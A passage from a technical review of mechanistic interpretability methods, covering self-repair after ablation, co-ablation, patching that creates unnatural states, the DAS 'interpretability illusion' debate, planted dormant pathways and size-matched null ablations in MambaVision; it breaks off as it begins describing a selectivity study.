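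But these experiments swapped the core's value, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, while Rushing and Nanda removed a head's output. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalisation matters for deletions and recommend controlling for it. The two percentages are also shares of different quantities. We can therefore conclude from the low figure that counterweights are more than a side effect of normalisation, but not that they explain all the self-repair after a deletion.

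The main experiments used one type of question and read the answer at a single token. They tested only components whose weights pointed to recognisable words, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is little evidence about the rest of the network. Ahmad and colleagues also do not rule out that some components become active only after an ablation. Two of the backup name movers had slopes too small to distinguish from zero, and a fixed response to the core does not explain why Wang and colleagues found them active after deleting the name movers.

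### Pairs of components and co-ablation

If one component can make up for another, the effect of ablating both will differ from the sum of their separate effects. For components $i$ and $j$, the difference is

$$I_{ij} = \mathrm{effect}(i, j) - \mathrm{effect}(i) - \mathrm{effect}(j)$$

For two heads in an OR arrangement, where either one is enough, each separate effect is zero and $I_{ij}$ is the whole joint effect.

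Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, measured this quantity in GPT-2 small on tests of gender bias, swapping in values from contrasting prompts instead of deleting components. The joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects for some pairs of heads and some pairs of MLP layers, and smaller for others. In the models with two core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues also found that at low doses, changing both neurons moved the later components by more than the two separate changes combined, perhaps because an unedited core neuron keeps supplying part of the signal.

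Testing every combination of components is rarely feasible, because even the 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL form 719,400 pairs. Yan and colleagues therefore mix each component's own value with its value from the contrasting prompt and use gradient descent to adjust the proportions, with a penalty that pushes each proportion towards 0 or 1. In GPT-2 medium, this method was 229 times faster than a greedy search, which adds one component at a time. The sets of components it found were nearly as effective as those from the greedy search. They were also more effective than sets made up of the components with the largest individual effects, so the individual scores had missed useful combinations.

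Co-ablation is a more targeted way to find backups. As Ahmad and colleagues describe it, Gong and colleagues first remove the main components for a task, then measure how much more damage ablating each remaining component does than it did in the intact network. If ablating a head does 0.1 logits of damage in the intact network and 1.3 after the name movers are removed, its score is 1.2. Khemais reports that Gong and colleagues applied co-ablation to nine models and found that backups distorted the usual importance scores.

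However, a component with a high score was not necessarily dormant. The Qwen counterweight would also score about 1.2, because its contribution rises from −2.95 to −1.79 when the core is at its midpoint. To distinguish a backup from a counterweight, a researcher would also need to check what the component does in the intact network and how it responds to smaller doses.

### Small effects without any repair

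Ablating a component can have little effect even if nothing compensates for its loss. Khemais proved this for an idealised network whose output is a sum of independent contributions, so that removing one component leaves all the others unchanged. In the two-component version of that network described earlier, patching either component flipped the answer, but zeroing either one did not.

The proof also covers any larger number of components. With ten components, each one could appear to control the answer under patching but appear not to matter under ablation. So patching can overstate a component's role while ablation understates it, although the proof does not show that they always do.

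Khemais also worked out what happens when an ablation removes everything that distinguishes two prompts. Suppose the output is +3 on a class-A prompt and −1 on a class-B prompt, and the removed components contributed +2 and −2. Both outputs become +1, so the network now gives answer A to every prompt, which is right for class A but wrong for class B. A researcher who tested only class-A prompts would find no errors, even though the network could no longer tell the classes apart.

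Real transformers only approximate this sum, because removing a head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. Khemais derived a formula for the resulting error and tested it in 39 ablations of small transformers. The idealised theory predicted the edited network less accurately when the error term was larger (rank correlation −0.83). A threshold cleanly separated good from bad predictions in the first 14 ablations but failed on the other 25, so there is no simple cut-off for when to trust the theory.

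### What a null result from one ablation supports

If ablating a component doesn't change the network's output on a set of prompts, the network can produce that output without the component's value, provided the rest of the network is free to respond. This is useful evidence for someone who wants to delete the component to save computation, but much weaker evidence that the component plays no part in the intact network.

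Ablation still has some use in finding circuits. Rushing and Nanda point out that self-repair is usually incomplete and that a few components tend to matter far more than the rest, so a search will usually find the most important ones. It is most likely to miss components near the cut-off, and those in narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete, as it was for the name movers.

Measuring a component's direct effect can help explain a null result. If the direct effect is large, something downstream is probably compensating for the edit, and holding the later components and the normalisation scale at their original values will show by how much. If the direct effect is also small, the component may still act through later components or overlap in function with others. Patching and co-ablation can test these possibilities. The evidence that a component's role is negligible is strongest when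 all of these tests show little effect on prompts from every class the component might distinguish.

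## Edits that work through pathways the model does not normally use

A successful edit can be as misleading as a null result. Swapping a value may change the answer as predicted by triggering a dormant pathway, even if the network does not normally produce its answer through the edited component. Forcing component $c$ to 20 did this in the worked network.

An edit can work through pathways the model does not normally use even if it sets no extreme values. It can do so by creating an out-of-distribution state, which is an internal state unlike any the network reaches on ordinary inputs, even if each of its parts is within its natural range. Suppose two neurons are both near 1 on some prompts and both near 5 on all the others. Patching the first neuron's value from a prompt where both are near 5 into a run where both are near 1 produces a pair near (5, 1). Each value is ordinary, but no prompt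 produces that pair. A later neuron that responds to the difference between the two values would receive a signal it never normally gets.

### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, proved that patching individual coordinates will produce such states for almost any shape that the natural states might form. Their simplest case is a disc of radius $r$. Measured from the centre, take one natural state at $(r, 0)$ and another at $(0, r)$. Copying the first coordinate of one into the other gives $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

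$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

The patched state is therefore outside the disc, even though both of its coordinates came from states inside it. The same can happen with any convex shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, where each coordinate can take any of its values regardless of the others.

The proof shows that some patches must leave the natural region, but not how many. If the two states are random points in the disc, about 90% of the mixtures still fall inside it.

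Grant and colleagues also measured real edits in Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts, and a method that learns which directions to swap. They also passed activations through a sparse autoencoder, which reproduces them only approximately. They compared the edited states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the least average movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the baseline distance between natural states.

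Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, found the same for sparse autoencoders. They used a different measure, the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of points. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance between reconstructed and real activations was 6.91, compared with 2.60 between two samples of real activations. So when a researcher edits a sparse autoencoder feature, the model's state may already be unusual before the edit.

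### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call an edited state's departure from the natural states divergence, and they consider it harmless if later computation ignores it. Suppose the next step multiplies the state $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, and the edit has added an unnatural vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$. Then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

and the result is the same as without $v$. Divergence can also be harmless when later layers read only the sign of a value. Swapping a 2 for a 5 may create a combination that never occurs, but the network will treat both as positive.

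Divergence is pernicious if it triggers a dormant pathway or changes behaviour in ways the experiment does not detect. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that receives four numbers and has three hidden units:

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad z_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network answers "A" if the three units add up to more than zero. Each class has two natural states, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Mean-difference patching adds this vector to the class-B states.

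| State | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to "A". The first works entirely through $z_3$, which is zero on every natural state. The second works through $z_1$, which also produces that answer on a natural input. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count both edits as successes.

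Grant and colleagues point out that the first success disappears if the edited state is moved to the nearest mixture of natural class-A states. The second success disappears too, because both edited states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint of the two class-A states, where all three units are zero. An effect can therefore vanish after such a correction even if it did not depend on a dormant unit, so the disappearance of the first success is weaker evidence of that dependence than it seems.

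The same edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts, so testing it in one context can miss them. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, "C", which becomes more likely as either $z_3$ or a signal from the surrounding text increases. The edited network answers "A" as intended when the signal is weak, but it answers "C" when the signal is between 0.75 and 1, although a signal of that strength would not produce "C" on its own.

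Whether divergence is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. A success through $z_3$ is enough to show that adding the vector makes the network answer "A", but not that the vector reproduces the way the network normally recognises class A. Even divergence that cancels out in $Wv$ may mislead a researcher studying individual weights, since each weight's contribution may have changed.

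### Subspace patching and distributed alignment search

Patching a whole component swaps everything it carries. Subspace patching swaps only the part along chosen directions. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, with activation $a$ on the current prompt and $a'$ on the other one, the patched activation is

$$a_{\mathrm{patched}} = a + \big((a' - a)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

The brackets contain the difference between the two activations along $v$. Everything at right angles to $v$ keeps its value from the current prompt.

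Finding $v$ is difficult. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, learns it. The researcher proposes a variable that the network might compute, such as whether the repeated name in an indirect-object prompt came first or second. The method runs many swaps between prompts that differ in this variable and uses gradient descent to adjust $v$ until the network answers as it should if the variable had changed. The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

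DAS can find information spread over many neurons, which patching one neuron at a time might miss. But it selects directions only by their effect on the answer, so the direction it finds may work through a pathway that is normally inactive.

### Building an illusion from two useless directions

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues showed how a direction can pass the DAS test although the network never uses it. Their toy network copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

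$$H_1 = x, \quad H_2 = 0, \quad H_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot H_1 + 2\cdot H_2 + 1\cdot H_3$$

The input affects the output only through $H_3$. $H_1$ varies with the input but is not connected to the output, and $H_2$ is connected to the output but is always zero.

Now suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the value from a run on 5. Swapping $H_1$ alone has no effect because the output ignores it, and swapping $H_2$ alone replaces zero with zero. But consider the direction that combines them equally, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference between the two runs is (4, 0, 4), so the formula adds (2, 2, 0) to the activation:

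$$(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), \qquad \text{output} = 2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$$

The output is exactly what a perfect patch would give, although $H_3$ still has its old value of 1. The difference in $H_1$ determined how far the patch moved along $v$, and that movement also switched on $H_2$.

The same thing can happen in GPT-2 small. On the indirect-object task, the name movers read the position signal that the S-inhibition heads write. The MLP in layer 8 is between these two groups of heads and seems to play no part. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the position signal in that MLP's neuron activations and, separately, in the residual stream after the layer. They then removed the part of each direction that had no route to the output, which was the part that the MLP's output matrix multiplies to zero in the first case and the part that the name movers' query matrices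 multiply to zero in the second.

| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means the network scores the other name higher. Removing the disconnected part barely reduces the effect of the residual stream direction but eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect, even though the disconnected part has no effect of its own. Swapping the whole MLP activation, which includes the MLP direction, slightly strengthens the network's prediction of the original name. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

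They found a stronger version in GPT-2 XL, where they learned a separate direction for each pair of facts. Patching along these directions often changed the recalled fact, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. They also proved that every such patch is equivalent to a ROME-style edit of the MLP's output weights. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had not located them, since an edit can create a pathway to the new answer in a layer that never stored the old one.

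Makelov and colleagues expect these directions to be common wherever an MLP sits between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP reads the residual stream, so its neurons will usually vary with the signal even if the MLP does nothing with it, which creates a disconnected direction. The MLP also has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so some pattern of neuron activations can write almost any vector, including the signal itself, which creates a dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream, where no earlier component can send the signal around the edit.

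### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the developers of DAS, object to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that such directions will be common in MLPs but regard them as facts about the geometry of the network. They argue that a direction the network really uses will often have a disconnected part too, because nothing in training keeps activations away from directions that later weights ignore.

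They showed this with the toy network. The direction that contains only $H_3$ is clearly genuine, and patching along it changes the output from 1 to 5. But after they removed the part of the direction that the output weights multiply to zero, patching raised the output only to 1.8. The direction kept just 20% of its effect, so it would count as an illusion by the standard applied to GPT-2.

That result depends on how the patch is scaled. The remaining direction is shorter than 1, and rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, brings the output back to 5. (Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the problem worse, but direct substitution gives 5.) The illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect without rescaling and all of it with rescaling, so neither version of the test distinguishes it in this network. The test is less trivial in GPT-2 because the MLP outputs 768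 numbers instead of one, and there it gave different results for the MLP and the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also dispute that the GPT-2 experiments would have fooled anyone. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They consider the 46.7% fall in the logit difference misleading, because lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would also reduce the difference by about 50% without changing any answer. In the experiments on facts, DAS had learned and tested each direction on the same pair. They would expect a direction fitted to one example to work on that example and probably on no others.

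These are good objections to the two experiments, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* itself reports that the effect is strongest with small datasets. If illusory directions always had low accuracy, researchers could rule them out by requiring high accuracy on new test examples. But the GPT-2 experiments couldn't settle whether a dormant pathway could also produce high accuracy on new examples, because nobody knew for certain which successful edits had worked through dormant pathways.

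### Planting pathways to get a known answer

Liu and Chen (2026) solved this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by building dormant pathways into real models. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and ran 1,405,500 edits across 928 configurations. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

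Each planted unit reads one direction $u$ in the normalised input $x$ of a later MLP:

$$\text{activation} = \mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x - b), \qquad b = \text{highest natural value of } u\cdot x + \text{a margin}$$

If $u\cdot x$ never exceeds 3 on the benchmark prompts and the margin is 0.5, the unit stays at zero until an edit pushes the value past 3.5. The models therefore answer every benchmark prompt as before. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time and made their effects strong enough to change answers. There were four designs:

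- Silent: new units that write directly to the output.
- Hijacked: the units drive one existing neuron.
- Distributed: the units drive 64 existing neurons.
- In-range: the units drive 128 existing neurons, but none of these neurons can leave its natural range, so only their combination is unusual.

The researchers ran each edit again with the planted units switched off to find out how it had worked. They counted an edit as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer in the first run and the answer changed back in the second.

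The experiment showed that DAS can be highly accurate on new examples without finding the mechanism the model normally uses. With the first three designs, DAS trained on the modified GPT-2 succeeded on 87 to 91% of new gender examples, and in 90 to 95% of those successes the planted units supplied more than half of the decision. Across all four models, that share of successes was 81 to 100%.

DAS relies on the planted units less often when the model's usual mechanism is easy to find. On the "is" or "are" task, where GPT-2 already has a strong signal, the planted units dominated at most 7% of its DAS successes with these designs, compared with 47 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen chose the strength of the pathways, so these percentages show what DAS does when a convenient pathway exists, but not how often one exists.

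### Distance from natural states is a poor guide

An obvious way to catch wrong-mechanism successes is to measure how far the edited state is from natural ones. Liu and Chen scored such measures by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. For example, if two wrong-mechanism successes are at distances 1 and 3, and two genuine ones are at 2 and 4, the wrong-mechanism success is further away in only one of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25, worse than guessing.

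On the gender task, distance to the nearest natural state separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46 across all models and designs. A measure that compares the edited state with the local shape of its natural neighbours did no better. On the other task, neither measure exceeded 0.62. The wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the decision, whereas the network's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

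Distance was more useful when the analysis included edits that had failed to produce the intended answer. Nearest-neighbour distance then had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.84 for identifying edits whose decision came mostly from the planted units. Distance therefore carries some information about whether an edit triggers unusual computation, but it does not help with successful edits, which are the ones researchers would want to publish.

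### Clamping the later layers

The test that Liu and Chen propose looks at what happens after the edit. It needs no knowledge of the planted pathways:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron, separately for each answer.
2. Run the edit and note the answer.
3. Run the edit again, forcing every later neuron to stay within the range it had on natural prompts with that answer.
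4. Measure how much of the decision disappears.

With $LD$ for the logit difference after the edit and $LD_{\mathrm{clamped}}$ for its value in the third step, the score is

$$\frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_{\mathrm{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median natural } |LD|}$$

Suppose an edit produces a logit difference of 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and the median difference on natural prompts is 3. The score is then (4 − 1) / 3 = 1, because unusual activity accounts for 3 of the edit's logit difference, as much as the entire difference on a typical natural prompt. If the unusual activity has no effect on later layers, the score is zero.

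For the silent, hijacked and distributed designs, this test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model. The scores are high partly because Liu and Chen labelled the edits by switching units off, which is almost the same as clamping a silent unit to its natural value of zero.

The clamping test mostly failed on the in-range design, which is the informative one. Its AUROC was 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models, because clamping individual neurons does nothing if none of them has left its range. Liu and Chen then tried moving each later layer's activations towards nearby natural combinations before clamping. This raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on the "is" or "are" task in Qwen. On the gender task it was only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test can therefore still miss a dormant pathway whose neurons all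 stay within their normal ranges.

### How common the problem is in unmodified models

The planted pathways prove that edits can work through routes the model does not normally use. Liu and Chen then looked for the same signs in unmodified models by measuring the share of successful edits with a clamping score above 1. For whole-component patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, that share was at most 0.8% in every model and task.

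They also made DAS's search harder by excluding the direction it had found before and the directions in which natural states vary most. Any success after the usual signal has been excluded is suspicious. In Pythia-6.9B, with one of the high-variance directions excluded, the restricted search still succeeded on 24 to 33% of examples, depending on the task. None of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. The likely explanation is that the genuine signal extends over more directions than they excluded, which supports Wu and colleagues' view that such successes need not be illusions.

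In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of the restricted search's 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task scored above 1 when Liu and Chen excluded one high-variance direction, as did 47 of 155 when they excluded four. On the gender task the shares were 14% and 12%. All of these cases involved edits at the last token and depended on normally active neurons that had left their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they can't confirm the cause without planted pathways. Later layers may also compensate for the clamping, which would distort the score. The search succeeded on only about 6% of examples, so roughly 30% of its successes is about 2% of its attempts.

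The figure of 0.8% indicates that ordinary edits on these tasks rarely depend on neurons outside their natural ranges. Whether they depend on unusual combinations of neurons is still unknown, because the test misses most pathways that stay within those ranges. In the models with planted pathways, the same cut-off caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the first three designs but at most 2.6% for the in-range design. The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention or other positions.

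### Flagging suspicious edits

Some software already warns researchers about unusual states. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes a library for studying reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. It measures how far a patched activation $a$ is from normal with the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a - \mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, so a deviation counts for more in directions where activations vary little. The library flags an activation if $D$ exceeds 2. It then labels the divergence pernicious if the patch changes the reward by at least 10% of the original difference between the two responses, and harmless otherwise.

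The second rule can't distinguish right mechanisms from wrong ones, because a genuine edit to an important component should also have a large effect. A cut-off of 2 would also flag nearly every activation unless the code rescales the distance. For activations with $d$ dimensions, the average of $D^2$ is $d$ if the mean and covariance are exact, so an ordinary activation in a model with 4,096 dimensions would have a distance of about 64. Nadaf did not validate the flag on known cases and describes it as a partial mitigation. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, a version of the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC from 0.28 to 0.82.

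Grant and colleagues suggested a more direct check that isolates the unnatural part of an edited state, adds it to other natural states and measures whether the output changes. This tests whether the later layers respond to the unnatural part, but not whether the original edit's success depended on it. In the benchmark, the check's AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.87. It was usually better than distance for the first three designs and usually worse than chance for the in-range one.

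### Keeping the edit close to natural states

The alternative to detecting bad edits is to avoid making them. Grant and colleagues do this by changing how DAS learns. For each swap, they average natural states that already have the values the edit is supposed to produce, and use this average $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$ as a target. They then add a penalty for the distance between the edited state $\hat h$ and the target:

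$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat h - h_{\mathrm{CL}}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\mathrm{CL}})$$

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty brought the edited states closer to natural ones without lowering the accuracy of DAS. When DAS was trained on a version of the penalty alone in a small artificial network, the earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007 and accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned directions also transferred better to classes that DAS had not seen, which is some evidence that these directions were closer to the ones the network uses.

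But the penalty reduces every kind of divergence, not just the pernicious kind, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. Liu and Chen's results make this a serious limitation, because their edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism often produced states that were already close to natural ones.

Liu and Chen therefore applied a penalty to the later layers instead. In GPT-2 with the first three planted designs, at least 98.5% of gender successes came mainly from the planted units without the penalty, and under 5% did with it. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so DAS could find the usual mechanism once the shortcut was penalized. When they excluded the usual signal from the search, the penalty reduced successes, but at least 92% of those that remained still came mainly from the planted units. The penalty can therefore steer a search towards a genuine mechanism only if the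 search can reach one.

Luo and colleagues correct the activation after editing it. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network often used to generate images, on one billion activations from a language model. They mix the edited activation with random noise in equal parts, then use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The diffusion model has learned what natural activations look like, so it tends to replace unnatural details and keep the broad content that the noise did not erase.

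With this correction, steering expressed the intended concept more strongly at the same level of fluency, both for sparse autoencoder features and for vectors that elicit traits such as "evil". Larger diffusion models gave better results. The method is a good way to reduce the damage from strong steering, but there are two reasons to be careful about using it to study mechanisms. First, the diffusion model handles one token and one layer at a time, without information about the rest of the prompt, so it can return an activation that is natural on its own but incompatible with the other tokens. Second, Luo and colleagues judged the correction by the steered model's text, which does not show whether the model produced that text by its usual route. Applying the correction to models with planted pathways would show how many edits still succeed through the wrong mechanism.

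## Damage that reflects the size or place of an edit

A component does not necessarily perform a task just because editing it makes the network worse at that task, though researchers often infer that it does. Any edit of the same size at the same place might have done as much harm, or the edit might have made the network worse at everything.

Suppose ablating an MLP block lowers a model's accuracy at arithmetic from 90% to 60%. If adding meaningless numbers of the same overall size to the block's output also lowers accuracy to 60%, the ablation is no evidence that the block does any arithmetic. Now suppose the meaningless numbers only lower accuracy to 88%, but the ablation also ruins the model's spelling and geography. In that case, the model needs what the block computes, but for other tasks as well as arithmetic.

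### Scrambling an edit without changing its size

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested whether size and place alone could explain the damage from mean ablation. Mean ablation replaces a block's output $x$ with its average output $\bar{x}$, which adds the perturbation $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the residual stream. Their size-matched null adds the same numbers in a different order, $\Pi\Delta$, where $\Pi$ is a random shuffle of the channels (the positions in the vector). Each shuffle stays the same for every image.

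For example, shuffling $\Delta = (3, -4, 0, 0)$ might give $(0, 3, 0, -4)$. Both vectors have length 5 and enter the network at the same point. If later layers are equally sensitive to every channel, the two will do similar damage. If later layers read only the first channel, the real ablation will have an effect and the shuffled one will not. Kousar and Zia define the content effect as

$$C = \text{accuracy with the null} - \text{accuracy with the real ablation}$$

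A positive value means that the real ablation does more harm than its size and place can explain.

They mainly studied MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which pass information along a sequence of image patches through a running state. They ablated each block on 50,000 images and compared the damage with the average over ten shuffles. To check that the test could detect a difference, they also ran it on two classifiers that use only attention, DeiT-Small and Swin-T. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, for some of the blocks.

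| Network and block | Real ablation | Shuffled null | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T, fifth | 1.13 | 1.29 | −0.16 |
| MambaVision-T, last | 0.23 | 0.04 | +0.19 |
| DeiT-Small, first | 1.36 | 10.11 | −8.75 |
| DeiT-Small, second | 9.66 | 5.44 | +4.22 |
| Swin-T, fourth | 1.92 | 0.92 | +1.01 |
| Swin-T, last | 0.81 | 2.06 | −1.25 |

Shuffled perturbations to the fifth block of MambaVision-T did at least as much damage as ablating it, although a standard analysis would call that block the most important because ablating it does more damage than ablating any other. The content effect averaged −0.016 points over all 12 blocks, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Only the last block had a content effect that survived correction for multiple tests, compared with seven of the 12 layers in DeiT-Small and eight of the 12 blocks in Swin-T.

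The place of an edit mattered as well as its size. Ablating either the second or the sixth block of MambaVision-T changed the residual stream by about 0.19 of its length, but performance fell by 0.08 points for the second block and 0.58 for the sixth. The second is a Mamba block and the sixth an attention block, and the network was generally more sensitive at the attention blocks. But MambaVision always puts its Mamba blocks before its attention blocks within a stage, so the experiment can't separate the effect of block type from that of depth.

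The near-equality also depends on the measure and the images. The probability that MambaVision-T gave to the right class differed between real and shuffled perturbations in almost every block. The rank of the right class among all 1,000 classes hardly differed, so Kousar and Zia interpret the differences in probability as changes in confidence. When they added noise to the images, ablating the first block did 4.1 points more damage than its null did.

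### When there is little damage to explain

A block whose ablation does only 0.1 points of damage can't have a positive content effect much larger than 0.1. Kousar and Zia point out that this makes it easier for MambaVision's blocks to appear to carry no content. The average damage per block was 0.34 points in MambaVision-T and 0.11 in the largest MambaVision, compared with 1.66 in Swin-T and 2.10 in DeiT-Small.

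They therefore also compared the content effects with the damage. Leaving out a correction for sampling noise, the content share is

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_b C_b^2}{\sum_b d_b^2}}$$

where $d_b$ is the damage from ablating block $b$. If two blocks cost 1 and 2 points and have content effects of +0.3 and −0.4, then $R = \sqrt{0.25/5} \approx 0.22$. Squaring also stops positive and negative effects from cancelling, as they largely do in a simple average. Swin-T's average content effect was only +0.07 points, although single blocks reached +1.01 and −1.25.

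The content share was 0.20 in MambaVision-T, 0.24 in Swin-T and 0.91 in DeiT-Small, so MambaVision-T is much like Swin-T by this measure. Removing any one block does less damage to MambaVision-T than to the other models, so the small absolute differences are not evidence that its blocks compute nothing useful.

### A null is also an edit

A shuffled null can hide a real content effect if the shuffling itself does a lot of damage. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, shuffling the perturbation caused a drop of 10.11 points, more than seven times the drop from the real ablation. A shuffle can move large numbers into channels that normally hold small ones, which may disrupt later layers.

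Kousar and Zia checked for this in MambaVision-T with a second null, which flips the signs of about half the numbers but keeps each one in its own channel, so large values can't move into unusual places. The average content effect was again close to zero, at −0.005 points. This null is weaker, though, because about half of its channels are the same as in the real ablation.

A null perturbation can also do too little damage to be a fair comparison. Earlier work had found that the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders changed a model's predictions far more than random perturbations of the same length did, and interpretability researchers called these errors pathological. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, questioned the comparison because real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, whereas the random perturbations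 favoured no direction.

They built a fairer control from the difference between two artificial activations with the same covariance as real ones. This control changed GPT-2 small's predictions much more than the old one. In the layer they studied most closely, its effect was nearly the same as that of the autoencoder errors, although the match varied between layers. The errors had seemed pathological largely because the old control was unrealistically harmless.

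Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in the baseline of an earlier experiment, in which Heimersheim had moved an activation towards another one. Such a move partly subtracts the original activation, which increased the effect. Matching the length of two edits therefore doesn't make them comparable if one removes existing information and the other only adds something new.

### Groups of blocks carry more than single blocks

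In MambaVision-T, ablating several blocks at once lowered accuracy by much more than the sum of their separate effects. If the blocks worked independently, the loss would be about equal to that sum. The table gives the losses in points.

| Blocks | Sum of single ablations | Ablated together | Separate shuffles | Shared shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six Mamba blocks | 1.06 | 3.90 | 1.27 | 1.80 |
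| All six attention blocks | 2.96 | 20.58 | 4.22 | 7.81 |

The last two columns are nulls for the whole group. With separate shuffles, the perturbations of different blocks no longer point in related directions, so they add up less in the residual stream. Two perturbations of length 1 have a combined length of 2 if they point the same way, but only 1.41 if they are at right angles. Kousar and Zia therefore also used the same shuffle for all the blocks in a stage, which preserves the angles between the blocks' perturbations.

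Across the three sizes of MambaVision, ablating a group of blocks did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single ablations added together. For the nulls with shared shuffles, the ratio was only 1.4 to 2.5. So what the blocks compute matters, but single ablations mostly fail to detect this, probably because of self-repair. A researcher who finds no content effect in single blocks should test them in groups.

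The evidence from pairs was weaker. Kousar and Zia compared the four most strongly interacting pairs with nulls that used a shared shuffle, and only one pair did more damage than its null could explain.

### Does the edit hurt only this task?

Comparing an edit with random perturbations of the same size can't rule out general damage. The edit may do more harm than those perturbations because it disrupts a computation that every task needs. To test for this, researchers have to measure the effect of the same edit on other tasks.

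In an informal early experiment, an independent researcher selected clusters of neurons that seemed to belong to a topic, such as athletes or toxic comments. Each cluster contained about 2 or 3% of the neurons in every MLP. The researcher added noise to a cluster and measured how well the model predicted keywords from texts on several topics. Performance fell smoothly as the noise increased, but it fell no more on the cluster's own topic than on the others. The clusters may have been badly chosen, so the result doesn't rule out topic-specific neurons. But it shows that a smooth response to the strength of an edit is not evidence that the edit is selective.

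Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested selectivity in five language models with up to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. For each task, they proceeded as follows:

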